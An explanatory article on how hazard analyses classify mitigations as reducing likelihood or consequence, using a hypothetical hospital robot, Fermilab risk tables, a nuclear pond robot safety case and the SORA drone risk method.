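# Mitigation in hazard analysis: reducing likelihood, reducing consequence, and the limits of written procedures

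## How a hazard analysis classifies mitigations

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people identify the ways a system could cause harm and record what they will do about each one. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Traditional Hazard Analysis* define it briefly as "investigating an accident before it happens". Engineers do this for aircraft, chemical plants, weapons, power stations and, more recently, autonomous vehicles. The result is usually a long table in which each row lists a hazard, its possible consequences, their severity and likelihood, and the measures meant to reduce the risk.

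People often make two observations about hazard analysis tables. The first is that most of the measures make an accident less likely, and few make it less harmful. The second is that many of the measures are only text, such as an instruction, a checklist or a rule, which reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Safety engineers have long accepted this weakness because trained staff carried out the instructions. The problem is harder when a machine replaces the staff, because anyone who claims the system is safe then has to say what will carry out the instructions instead. Whether either observation holds depends a good deal on how the measures are sorted, and people sort them in more than one way.

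### Hazard, accident, risk, mitigation

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, defines its basic terms in ways most safety engineers would recognise. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. An accident, which the standard calls a "mishap", is an event or series of events that kills, injures or does damage. Risk combines the severity of the accident with its probability. For example, a wet floor is a hazard and a fall is the accident. The same wet floor poses a higher risk on a ward full of frail patients than in a locked store room.

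The same standard defines a mitigation as any action that eliminates the hazard, so that the accident can no longer happen, or, failing that, reduces the accident's likelihood or severity.

Some fields define mitigation more narrowly. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), on the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator at CERN, separates preventive barriers, which lower the frequency of an event, from mitigative barriers, which lower the severity of what follows. Engineers in the chemical industry mostly make the same distinction. Under this definition, the sentence "most mitigations reduce likelihood" is false, because a measure that reduces likelihood does not count as a mitigation. Anyone who compares a military hazard table with one from a refinery should check which definition each uses before counting mitigations. The broad military definition is more useful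 for comparing industries because it covers every measure.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry linen and medicines along its corridors. The figures that follow are invented, but they make the arithmetic visible. The robot meets a person in its path 1,000 times a year. Once in 1,000 meetings it fails to stop. In half of those failures it hits the person, and one in ten of the people it hits suffers a serious injury:

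1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05 serious injuries a year, or one every twenty years.

Each class of mitigation attacks a different factor in that product.

Giving the robot a separate corridor counts as elimination if the corridor stays empty of people, because the number of meetings, and therefore of injuries, falls to zero. If cleaners go in ten times a year while the robot is running, the same calculation gives 0.0005 injuries a year. Under a stricter definition, the corridor only isolates people from the hazard, and elimination would mean getting rid of the robot.

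A backup sensor that catches 90% of the failures to stop reduces them from one a year to 0.1, and injuries fall to 0.005 a year. This is likelihood reduction because the sensor makes collisions less frequent without changing their severity.

Padding on the robot's front reduces consequence instead of likelihood. The robot still hits somebody once every two years, but padding that halves the chance of serious injury in a collision lowers the expected total to 0.025 serious injuries a year. Padding in a hospital also needs disinfecting, and a porous foam bumper might prevent a few bruises but cause an infection. The Department of Defense warns more generally that a measure that suits one discipline may create hazards in another.

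The classes overlap, because one measure can reduce both likelihood and consequence. Slowing the robot does both. Its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, and its impact energy is ½mv², where m is the mass, so halving the speed cuts both to a quarter. A 100 kg robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop and carries 200 joules. At 1 metre per second it needs 25 centimetres and carries 50 joules. If the robot also takes half a second to react, its total stopping distance falls from 2 metres to 75 centimetres, which is a little over a third of the original. The shorter distance means that the robot stops before reaching some people it would have hit, and the lower energy means less harm to those it still hits. An analyst who has to choose one class for "reduce speed" will leave out one of these effects,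 and anyone who later counts the mitigations in each class will miss it too.

### What a written rule removes

Suppose a rule now requires staff to step aside when the robot approaches. If 80% of people follow it, and stepping aside works 90% of the time, the rule removes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the risk, which lowers serious injuries from 0.05 to 0.014 a year. If nobody follows it, the figure stays at 0.05. The rule's wording and its row in the hazard table are the same in both cases.

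In general, where *c* is compliance (the share of occasions on which people do what the rule states) and *e* is effectiveness (the share of the risk that disappears on those occasions):

risk afterwards = risk before × (1 − *c* × *e*).

Even with perfect compliance, the rule would remove only 90% of the risk in this example, which the backup sensor does without relying on anyone's compliance. The rule removes more risk than padding as long as compliance stays above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. However, *c* has to cover everyone the robot meets. If a third of them are patients and visitors who have never seen the rule, 80% compliance among the staff is 53% overall, and the rule removes 48% of the risk, which is less than padding removes.

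Average compliance is also misleading, because the rule only helps if people follow it when the robot fails. Suppose the failures cluster in the evening rush, when the corridors are crowded and only 40% of people step aside. The rule then removes 36% of the risk, whatever the yearly average is. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for assessing the risk of autonomous systems while they run, gives each barrier (a measure that should stop one event from leading to the next) a probability of success that may depend on the conditions around the system. A hazard analysis should treat a rule the same way, though this requires data on how compliance varies with conditions.

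Analysts who want to quantify human error estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person gets a given task wrong when it comes up. A fair objection is that this number does not explain why the person got it wrong. The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar objection to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, a pressure or a temperature departed from the design. HAZOP treats human behaviour only as compliance with a procedure or deviation from it, and the team does not ask why the deviation made sense to the person at the time. If a nurse pushing a bed deviates because she has nowhere to step, retraining her will not raise *c*, but a wider corridor might.

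Devices have their own version of *c*, since a sensor with a dirty lens is as useless as a rule that everyone ignores. But a technician can test a sensor every morning, and the same fault will produce the same result each time, while compliance varies with the workload, the rota and the time since anyone last mentioned the rule. The Department of Defense in effect requires a programme to check both factors for devices and procedures, by verifying that each mitigation is in place and validating that it works.

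The drift matters most when a rule is one of several mitigations. With the backup sensor, the padding and the rule all in place, the residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.0007 serious injuries a year. If the rule no longer has any effect, the residual risk is 0.0025, more than three times as high. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures fail independently, but a crowd that blocks the sensor's view may also leave nobody room to move.

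### The bow-tie diagram and the event in the middle

The bow-tie diagram is a common way to draw all this. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, a page of guidance for defence projects, the oil and gas industry first developed it for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The diagram has one event, the "top event", in the middle. Lines fan out to the threats that could cause it on the left and the consequences that could follow on the right, which gives the diagram its bow-tie shape. The analyst draws barriers across the lines, on the left to make the top event less likely and on the right to limit its consequences. Barriers on either side may be technical or procedural, and the Ministry suggests colour-coding them to distinguish the two.

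A bow-tie diagram sorts measures into those that reduce likelihood and those that reduce consequence, but only relative to the event in the middle, which the analyst chooses. *Top event*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guide for people who draw bow-ties, defines this event as the point at which control over the hazard is lost, when the situation is unsafe but no accident has happened yet. For driving on a busy motorway, it could be losing control of the car. The Authority adds that if the diagram misses the area of interest, moving the top event further left or right may help. This is sensible advice for understanding a system, but the move can also change whether a measure counts as reducing likelihood or reducing consequence.

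Three choices of middle event for the hospital robot show how much the classification of measures depends on that choice. "Left" means a measure counts as prevention, and "right" means it counts as recovery or consequence reduction.

| Measure | Main sensor misses a person | Robot hits a person | Person suffers a serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup sensor | right | left | left |
| Stepping aside | right | left | left |
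| Padding | right | right | left |
| First aid | right | right | right |

Every measure on the list is recovery when the missed detection is in the middle of the drawing, but all of them except first aid become prevention when the serious injury is there instead. The backup sensor still reduces the injuries to 0.005 in all three drawings.

In real safety cases, the same barrier can be classed as prevention in one diagram and recovery in another. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes bow-ties from a case that NASA used to obtain approval from the Federal Aviation Administration for a fleet of small drones to fly beyond their pilots' sight. In one diagram, the top event is a manned aircraft entering the drones' airspace, and loss of safe separation between the aircraft and a drone is a consequence. In another, loss of safe separation is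 the top event and the intrusion is a threat. The same barriers stand between those two events in both diagrams: avoidance manoeuvres, an independent means of aborting the flight, and emergency procedures. They are recovery barriers in the first diagram and prevention barriers in the second, and both classifications are correct. *ReSonAte* describes the general pattern as a chain, where a consequence in one part of a bow-tie serves as a threat or top event in the next, and the chain can be split into separate diagrams at any convenient link.

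A worked example from the UK Ministry of Defence has a similar complication. Its top event is structural damage to a ship from fire or explosion in the magazine, the compartment that holds the ammunition. Fire detection and boundary cooling (cooling the bulkheads around a fire) are classed as preventive barriers because they prevent that damage, although both act mainly once something is already burning or overheating. If the top event were the fire itself, they would move to the right-hand side of the diagram, with the barriers that reduce consequences.

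Defining in advance which event counts as the accident settles most questions about how to classify a mitigation. If the collision is the accident, the robot's sensor reduces likelihood and its padding reduces consequence. However, the Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that hurts someone or damages something. Under that definition, padding that turns injuries into harmless bumps lowers the probability of a mishap. A count of likelihood measures against consequence measures is therefore not very informative unless the person counting also states which event it refers to.

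### The preferred order of measures

Occupational safety agencies teach the hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures from most to least dependable. Elimination comes first, followed by substitution, such as using a lighter robot, and then engineering controls, such as the backup sensor. Administrative controls, which include rules, training and signs, come fourth. Personal protective equipment, such as shin guards for the hospital's nurses, comes last.

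MIL-STD-882E contains a similar ranking under the name "system safety design order of precedence". In descending order, a programme should:

1. eliminate the hazard through the choice of design or material;
2. alter the design to reduce the severity or the probability of an accident;
3. add engineered features or devices;
4. provide warning devices;
5. use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

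A programme moves down the list when the measures higher up are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a May 2026 supplement to the service's safety instruction, still applies this order wherever system safety work shapes design requirements.

Below elimination, a measure's rank depends on whether it works through a design change, a device, an alarm or a person, not on its class. Measures that reduce likelihood can share a rank with measures that reduce consequences, so the robot's sensor and its padding rank equally although they belong to different classes. Procedures can also belong to either class. "Step aside" reduces the likelihood of a collision and "call the emergency team at once" reduces its consequences, but both have the lowest rank.

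Procedures and training are at the bottom of the order because they are "susceptible to human error" and "susceptible to personnel turnover", according to the older Air Force version, which the reference site AcqNotes reproduces in *System Safety Precedence*. This means *c* is uncertain now and will change as trained people leave. That version also barred programmes from relying on a written warning alone for the two worst categories of hazard unless they had a specific waiver. The 2012 wording is softer. For hazards that could kill, disable or cause comparable losses, relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment "should be avoided".

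The Department of Defense is stricter in that no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move an accident to Eliminated, the lowest of its six probability levels, which start at Frequent. Even if the hospital reached 100% compliance with its rule, the hazard would still not count as Eliminated. This matters in the Department's risk matrix, where a hazard with catastrophic severity and Occasional probability counts as High risk. Lowering either the severity or the probability by one step brings the risk to Serious, but if the severity stays catastrophic, the risk cannot fall below Medium unless the hazard is eliminated.

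The Department describes the order as one of decreasing effectiveness, which is probably right as a general tendency but does not hold in every case. Padding ranks two places above the rule but removes 50% of the robot's risk, while the rule removes 72% at 80% compliance. In health care and asbestos removal, protective equipment is often the most important measure because the job requires handling the hazard. A better reason to follow the order is that it protects against misjudging how well a measure will work. The padding will still remove about half the risk next year, while the rule could remove anywhere from none to 90% of it, depending on compliance, and the hospital may not find out how much until the robot fails to stop.

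### Three meanings of "dominate"

People who say that likelihood reduction dominates hazard analysis can mean that likelihood measures are the most numerous, that they remove the most risk, or that engineers prefer them. The robot example shows that these are different claims. A realistic list of its mitigations would include six that lower likelihood (the backup sensor, the step-aside rule, a warning beep, floor markings, staff training and a monthly brake test), plus the padding and perhaps the separate corridor. Likelihood measures are easily the most numerous, and the analysis methods contribute to this. The MIT slides note that failure modes and effects analysis, which goes through a design part by part, tends to encourage redundancy.

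The number of mitigations is almost no guide to how much risk they remove. Ten signs that each remove 5% of the remaining risk together remove about 40%, which is less than one piece of padding removes. The corridor is a single row in the table and removes all of the risk.

Both rankings put elimination first and written procedures, which fill many hazard tables, at or near the bottom. Neither ranks reducing likelihood above reducing consequence. A reader can check a claim about number with only the table and a stated accident, and a claim about preference by reading the standards. Checking a claim about effect requires failure rates and, for every procedure listed, a value of *c* from the place where people are supposed to follow it.

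## Nuclear and accelerator sites: why most measures reduce likelihood

Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory near Chicago, labels each safety measure in its published risk tables P for preventive or M for mitigative. A P measure lowers the likelihood of an event and an M measure lowers its consequences, so "mitigative" here has the narrower of the two meanings described earlier. A count of the labels shows that measures that reduce likelihood are more numerous, but not by much.

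### Counting the measures at Fermilab

Fermilab's *Summary of Baseline and Residual Risks* covers the near detector of NOvA, a neutrino experiment. Most of its rows refer to a common table for the whole laboratory, and only two hazards have their own measures: the oil inside the detector, which contains an irritant called pseudocumene, and being unable to get out of the building or the underground hall in an emergency. Together, these hazards have 13 P entries and 8 M entries, but Fermilab repeats the same measures for different groups of people. Without the repeats, there are six P measures and four M measures.

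The common table, Fermilab's *Summary of Baseline and Residual Risks for Standard Industrial Hazards* (2023), is much longer. These are the counts for its first five groups of hazard, as they affect people who work inside the facility:

| Hazard group | Lowers likelihood (P) | Lowers consequence (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers and radio-frequency energy | 9 | 1 |
| Toxic materials | 10 | 9 |
| Flammable and combustible materials | 10 | 10 |
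| Electrical energy | 27 | 17 |
| Heat and extreme cold | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 73 | 51 |

Measures that reduce likelihood make up 59% of the 124 entries, but their share varies widely by hazard. Nearly every measure against lasers and radio-frequency energy reduces likelihood, while measures for flammable materials are split evenly between the two classes. Repetition inflates the electrical figures. Those rows cover similar hazards in different kinds of equipment, and their 27 P entries repeat about six measures: enclosures, keys issued for the day, training, work procedures, overcurrent protection, and monitors that shut off the power when too much current leaks to ground. The 17 M entries repeat about five measures.

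Some of the labels are also debatable. Fermilab labels ground current monitors M for electric shock and P for fire, which is reasonable because the two hazards have different central events in the bow-tie. It is harder to see why testing an alarm for fire or low oxygen is labeled P, since the alarm does nothing until the fire has started or the oxygen has dropped. Clothing that protects against cold burns is also P, although the federal handbook that Fermilab follows always treats protective equipment as mitigative. Conversely, limits on combustible material near electrical equipment are M even though they apply before anything is burning. Moving the eight questionable entries to the other column changes the count from 73 P and 51 M to 69 P and 55 M.

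The observation that many measures are only text is rather better supported. About 67 of the 124 entries are procedures, permits, reviews, inspections, training, signs or protective equipment, all of which depend on what people do. They account for 51 of the 73 P entries but only 16 of the 51 M entries. These counts exclude the fire crews and the staffed alarm centre, which also depend on people but are more than written instructions.

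In the NOvA tables the pattern is reversed. Only 4 of the 13 P entries are procedures or training, because the main safeguards against an oil leak are plastic modules and a containment membrane. All eight M entries depend on people using the spill kit and eye wash or following the evacuation instructions. Written measures are common in both sets of tables, but they fall into more than one class.

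One laboratory cannot represent the whole industry, and some sites' records are harder to count. Jefferson Lab's *Hazard Analysis and Mitigation for Operations LCLSII* also uses a worksheet with a risk code before and after mitigation, but it lists the measures under the heading "Safety Procedures/Practices/Controls/Training", which does not separate those that act on likelihood from those that act on consequence. Anyone counting the measures would have to classify each one, and those classifications would be as open to dispute as the Fermilab labels.

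### One step for each measure

Fermilab takes its method from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020), also known as DOE-HDBK-1163-2020. This is a handbook of good practice, and following it is voluntary. Analysts first rate each hazard as if it had no controls at all, using four bands of likelihood and four levels of consequence. For workers, a High consequence means death or a permanently disabling injury, Moderate means a stay in hospital, and Low means minor injuries. The two ratings together give a risk from I (of major concern) to IV (of minimal concern):

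| Consequence | Anticipated: more than once in 100 years | Unlikely: once in 100 to 10,000 years | Extremely unlikely: once in 10,000 to 1 million years | Beyond extremely unlikely: less than once in 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | I | I | II | III |
| Moderate | II | II | III | IV |
| Low | III | III | IV | IV |
| Negligible | IV | IV | IV | IV |

A risk of III or IV is acceptable, while a risk of I or II needs controls. The analyst may credit each control with one "bin drop", a single step down in either likelihood or consequence, but not both. If the risk is still I or II with the controls credited, the hazard becomes a candidate for more controls and further analysis, often quantitative. Fermilab states the same rule at the top of its tables for other parts of the site.

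In the matrix, an acceptable risk is easier to reach by reducing consequence than by reducing likelihood. A hazard that starts as Anticipated and High reaches an acceptable III after two steps down in consequence but needs three in likelihood. An analyst who only wanted to finish the table quickly would therefore look for ways to reduce consequence. The one-step limit encourages long lists of measures, because no single measure, however good, can make a serious risk acceptable.

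The steps between likelihood bands are also large, since each of the two middle bands covers a factor of 100. For people who handle lead bricks, Fermilab lowers the likelihood of exposure from Anticipated to Extremely Unlikely, a reduction of at least a hundredfold. The only two P measures are a limit of ten bricks moved per day and a training course. In the notation used for the hospital robot, their combined *c* × *e* would have to be at least 0.99. If they fail independently and contribute equally, each has to remove 90% of the risk. That may be achievable, but a worker who absorbed little of the training is probably also more likely to exceed the limit. The other measures on that row are protective equipment and exposure sampling, so Fermilab lowers the risk from II to IV without any engineered safeguard.

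A matrix also makes it easy to miss mistakes. Parvati Consulting (2022) told a workshop for energy contractors that misusing a risk matrix yields "a hollow promise of safety". Fermilab rates the exposure of facility workers to ammonia, after controls, as Unlikely in likelihood and Moderate in consequence, with a risk of IV. The matrix gives II for that combination, which would mean the hazard needed more controls. This is probably a typing error, since replacing Moderate with Negligible would make the row consistent. A reader who looked only at the final ratings would not notice it.

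### A robot in a fuel storage pond

Fermilab's tables describe measures for work done by people. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond where spent reactor fuel sits under more than ten metres of water. The robot combines machine learning with a program that follows explicit rules. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the nuclear site company Sellafield Ltd commented on the safety case.

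UK health and safety law requires the operator to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in practice means taking every reasonable measure. Operators normally show this by following recognised good practice and standards, and use cost-benefit analysis only where none of these fits. Some risks are so high that they are unacceptable outside exceptional circumstances. As Anderson and Dennis describe it, ALARP does not favour reducing likelihood over reducing consequence, and a reasonable reduction in either counts.

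The operator compares the alternatives in what the UK nuclear industry calls an optioneering study, and Anderson and Dennis assume that such a study has already found an autonomous robot necessary. They mention that the robot's propellers could splash contaminated water, that the robot could break down and be impossible to retrieve, and that hydrogen could explode at the surface of the pond. They work through a different hazard, a collision between the robot and the pond or its contents.

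They put the consequence of a collision at less than 2 millisieverts (mSv, a measure of the health risk from radiation), based on experience of such ponds. A real site would use its own figure. They say the same approach would work for consequences of up to 20 mSv, which is still below the basic safety level for workers on the site.

Anderson and Dennis then remark that a designer can reduce either the consequence, "which is typically fixed", or the likelihood. Most of the design effort for a robot therefore goes into "occurrence barriers", which stop the unwanted event from happening. The barriers that protect people afterwards are usually outside the robot. This makes sense for a pond, because the robot's designer cannot change how radioactive the fuel is, how deep the water is or who works nearby. However, the remark comes from a short paper about one invented robot, and they offer no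 survey of nuclear robots to support it.

If a person were steering the robot, the hazard table could contain an instruction to keep it away from the walls. With nobody steering, the safety case must include another way to prevent a collision. Anderson and Dennis offer two designs.

### Whiskers that cut the power

In the simpler design, flexible whiskers surround the robot. When a whisker touches an obstacle, it presses a small switch, which opens a safety relay and cuts power to the propellers. This mechanism is separate from the robot's control system, so it works even if the software has misread an image, chosen a bad route or crashed.

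Anderson and Dennis admit that this is crude. An intelligent robot might steer around the obstacle or back away from it, while one with whiskers can only stop. It also coasts after losing power, so the whiskers must be long enough for it to stop before it hits the obstacle. Someone may then have to fetch it from the middle of the pond, and failing to retrieve the robot is another hazard on their list. The whiskers could make that hazard worse if the operator has no safe way to restart the robot.

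Engineers understand switches and relays very well, so they can predict what the chain will do when a whisker bends and estimate defensibly how often it will fail. They can take credit for the guard without showing that the robot's artificial intelligence is reliable. Anderson and Dennis are "reasonably certain" that a site could use this design now.

They still want a minimal claim that the guard will not have to act too often, and that claim presumably has to rest on the robot's ordinary navigation. Suppose the guard fails on one contact in 1,000 (an invented figure). If the robot touches something ten times a year, the guard will let through about one collision a century. If it touches something 1,000 times a year, the guard will let through about one a year, even though it is just as reliable. Frequent contact also wears out the parts.

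Anderson and Dennis also worry that frequent trips encourage the operator to ignore the guard or disable it. A robot that stops every few minutes is a nuisance to operators with a job to finish. If they switch the guard off for 5% of the surveys, the average chance of failure rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 20, even though no part of the guard has broken. The safety of the pond now depends on a rule to leave the guard switched on, which is a written procedure with its own value of *c*. Using a relay in place of the person who steers removes one procedure, but whoever supervises the robot must still follow this one.

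### A rule-based controller with a second sensor

The more ambitious design tries to keep the benefits of autonomy by letting the robot avoid the obstacle. It works in four stages:

1. A machine-learning program classifies the images from the robot's camera. The robot uses it to navigate, and it can also detect an obstacle.
2. A separate collision sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), looks for obstacles independently. Its software is conventional, and engineers develop it under an established safety standard.
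3. A voting unit compares the two. The voting is one-out-of-two, which means that a warning from either source is enough.
4. A rule-based controller receives the warning, finds the rule that fits the situation and acts on it, for example by turning away. It then senses its surroundings again and repeats the cycle.

With this voting, the robot misses an obstacle only if the classifier and the sensor both miss it. If the classifier misses one obstacle in ten and the sensor one in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. However, Anderson and Dennis say that it is not yet feasible to place a safety claim on the machine-learning program, so the safety case can use only the sensor's figure of one in 1,000, as if the classifier might miss everything. The failures may also not be independent, since cloudy water could blind both a camera and a lidar. False alarms add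 up too, because the robot swerves unnecessarily every time the classifier reports an obstacle that is not there.

The controller uses explicit rules because engineers can check them. The rules define the situations the robot can be in, and a technique called model checking tests whether a property, such as "the robot always turns away from a detected obstacle", holds in all of them. Some tools check the program itself instead of a simplified model of it. Anderson and Dennis know of no tool of that kind that can also check timing, and a robot that turns too late will still hit the obstacle. They propose adding timers that monitor the controller and trigger a safe default if it takes too long. One default they suggest is the complete stop used in the simpler design.

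Anderson and Dennis say this design is not usable yet because the tools are not ready. Their example of a tool for checking rule-based programs is academic software that depends on Java, whereas a nuclear site would want a language and operating system made for safety-critical work. To satisfy the regulator, the developers would also have to show that they controlled the development properly, and someone independent would have to check the finished software and its testing. Anderson and Dennis believe the method is sound, only the languages and toolsets are missing, and the design could be feasible in the medium term.

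That may be a little optimistic. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop in which Dennis took part, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. They agree that rule-based systems are often easier to verify than machine learning, although machine learning usually copes better with larger problems. They also describe how physical tests of a robot arm for capturing space debris revealed gaps that simulation had not shown. Similarly, model checking can establish that the robot in the pond turns away whenever its sensor reports a wall, but only physical tests can establish how often the sensor reports one.

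Both designs reduce likelihood. Whichever one the site chooses, a collision that happens anyway will cause the same dose as before.

### Why the likelihood column is longer

The consequence of an accident is fixed mainly for people who arrive after someone else has decided how much harmful material to keep and where to put it. Someone designing a robot for an existing pond is in that position. Anderson and Dennis give the usual explanation, which is that measures there reduce likelihood because the material and the people near it are already in place. This explanation does not fit Fermilab, which claims a lower consequence for 23 of the 26 hazards covered by the 124 measures counted above, if shock, electrical flash and fire count separately. Some of these claims rest on hardware, such as ventilation, fire-resistant stairways and circuits that drain stored energy. The Department of Energy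 also ranks reducing the amount of hazardous material second only to elimination and substitution, and less material usually means a smaller accident.

A better explanation is that the designer often does not control the containment. The pond, the ventilation and the emergency plan are outside the robot builder's control, so those measures appear in someone else's safety case. Fermilab runs its own buildings and has a fire department on site, and its table for flammable materials lists equal numbers of P and M measures. For escape from the NOvA hall, M measures outnumber P measures three to two. Two sites are not enough to settle the matter, but if the explanation is right, the gap should shrink or reverse when the designer controls what happens after the event. Small drones are a useful test because their designers can influence how hard the aircraft hits the ground.

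Eliminating a hazard often means giving up the task. The sure way to prevent a robot from colliding with the pond is to keep it out of the pond, but then either nobody surveys the fuel or a person has to do it. This is one reason elimination is rare in hazard tables, and another is that eliminated hazards tend to drop out of them. Neither reason explains why the remaining measures should reduce likelihood instead of consequence. If anything, elimination adds to the likelihood column when it does appear, because the Department of Energy defines it as preventive. Fermilab normally prohibits machining beryllium, a toxic metal, and this restriction appears in the table as part of a P measure.

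The way analysts rate severity could matter too. If they always rate the worst credible case, a measure that makes deaths rarer without ruling them out does not lower the severity rating. Padding on the hospital robot halves the number of serious injuries, but a serious injury remains credible, so the severity rating would stay the same. An analyst who needed a lower risk rating would have to look for measures that reduce likelihood instead.

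This is plausible in general, but Fermilab's ratings are more generous. In most of its rows, Fermilab lowers the consequence of an electric shock from High (a possible death) to Low (minor injuries). It bases this on protective equipment and the ground current monitors, but it says the monitors exist to protect equipment and provide only "some shock mitigation". A stricter analyst would probably leave the consequence at High. Many of the measures would then stay in the M column without lowering the rating, and people might stop listing them.

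The last explanation is that the people who write these tables have instructions to prefer prevention. Unlike the two rankings described earlier, the Department of Energy's hierarchy of controls puts preventive measures ahead of mitigative ones, both among engineered controls and among administrative controls. The department's reason is that preventing a release protects everyone, whereas a respirator protects only the person wearing it. The NOvA tables fit this reasoning, since they list three P measures and no M measures to protect the public from the detector's oil.

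Of these explanations, ownership of the containment and the written preference for prevention fit the evidence best. Even their combined effect is not very strong, since the result at Fermilab is only 59%.

### How much risk the measures remove

The number of measures is a poor guide to how much risk they remove, as the hospital robot illustrated, but Fermilab's ratings before and after controls allow a rough check. Across the same 26 hazards, the likelihood ratings fall by a total of 66 steps and the consequence ratings by 48. Likelihood therefore accounts for 58% of the steps, almost the same as its 59% share of the entries. By Fermilab's own judgement, then, the likelihood measures are more numerous and also achieve a slightly larger total reduction.

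This is weak evidence, because the steps are not equal. A step in likelihood is roughly a factor of 100, while a step in consequence might be the difference between a death and a hospital stay, or between a minor injury and none. The ratings are also the analysts' opinions, made using the same one-step rule that encourages them to list several measures.

The NOvA hazard of being trapped underground shows that the number of steps can exceed the number of relevant measures. Fermilab lists two P measures, a training course and a backup generator, and lowers the likelihood by two steps. It lists three M measures, all evacuation instructions, and lowers the consequence by three steps, from High to Negligible. The rule allows one step for each measure, but one of the three instructions tells people in the surface building where to assemble, which does not help anyone underground. With only two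 M measures, the consequence for people underground should fall to Low. This may be a mistake, but the risk rating would be IV either way.

In other rows, the measures outnumber the steps. For its most powerful lasers, Fermilab lists five P measures: a light-tight enclosure, a locked or interlocked system, a planning review, a lockout procedure and warning signs. The likelihood falls by three steps, so under the one-step rule at least two of the five earn no credit, and the table does not show which.

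## Small drones: a method that scores consequence reduction

Many drone flights are too risky for the rules that cover hobby flying but do not justify the full certification that an airliner needs. European aviation authorities assess these flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method that gives points for making a crash less harmful. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, developed SORA, and the current edition is *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted it for Europe in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

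The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. EASA chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do.

### How a flight gets its ground risk class

The ground risk class is a score, from 1 to 10 before mitigation, for how much harm a drone is likely to do on the ground if its crew lose control of it. The operator reads it from a table, using the drone's largest dimension, its maximum speed and the highest population density anywhere in the flight area or the safety margin around it. These are the columns for smaller drones:

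| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

Each point represents roughly a factor of ten in risk. The columns differ because a bigger, faster drone sweeps a larger area of ground when it crashes. EASA assumes 6.5 square metres for a 1-metre drone and 65 for a 3-metre one.

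The method uses the highest speed the designer allows, even if the pilot plans to fly more slowly. EASA's reason is that a drone out of control may not keep to the plan. A rule to fly slowly therefore doesn't change the drone's column at this step, but a lower maximum speed in the design can move it to a better one.

The operator then subtracts points for mitigations. A flight that still scores above 7 is outside SORA. Otherwise, the operator combines the score with an air risk class, from a to d, based on the chance of meeting a manned aircraft. The result is a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, which sets how much the operator must prove about 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and the reliability of the radio link.

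Each objective and mitigation has a level of robustness. At low robustness, the operator usually only has to declare that the measure is good enough. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and at high robustness the authority, or a body it designates, checks the claim. Robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how much the measure reduces risk and one for how good the evidence is, so a parachute that greatly reduces risk but has poor evidence is rated low.

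### Four ways to lower the score

SORA's central event is loss of control, and all four ground mitigations affect what happens after it. In a bow-tie diagram with that event in the middle, they would all reduce consequences. Treating the accident as the moment a drone hits a person separates them better:

| Mitigation | Points removed | Class | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering | 1 or 2 | Likelihood | Nobody for 1 point; the flight planner for 2 |
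| Limits on where and when to fly | 1 or 2 | Likelihood | The flight planner and the crew |
| Ground observation | 1 | Likelihood | The crew, throughout the flight |
| Softer impact | 1 or 2 | Consequence, and sometimes likelihood | Sometimes the pilot for 1 point; nobody in flight for 2 |

None of these eliminates the hazard. Controlled ground, where the operator keeps all bystanders out, comes closest, but it still scores 1 or more. No combination of measures to keep people out of the drone's path can bring the score below the one for controlled ground.

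The first point for sheltering corrects the pessimistic assumption that everyone is outdoors. It is hardly a mitigation, because the operator changes nothing. EASA cites research that people spend at most 10% of their time outside, and expects most drones under 25 kg not to break through buildings, except for structures such as tents and glass roofs. But the 10% is an average. If 30% of the residents are in their gardens on a sunny Saturday, the expected deaths are three times what the credit implies. EASA accepts this variation but does not allow the credit over outdoor crowds.

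The second point for sheltering requires restricted flying hours, such as flying only at night, and the planner has to keep to them. Limits on place and time work similarly. For example, a drone might cross a market square only when the market is closed. The operator must show that this removes about 90% of the people at risk to earn one point, or about 99% to earn two. To prevent double counting, an operator who claims two points for sheltering cannot also claim points for limits on place and time.

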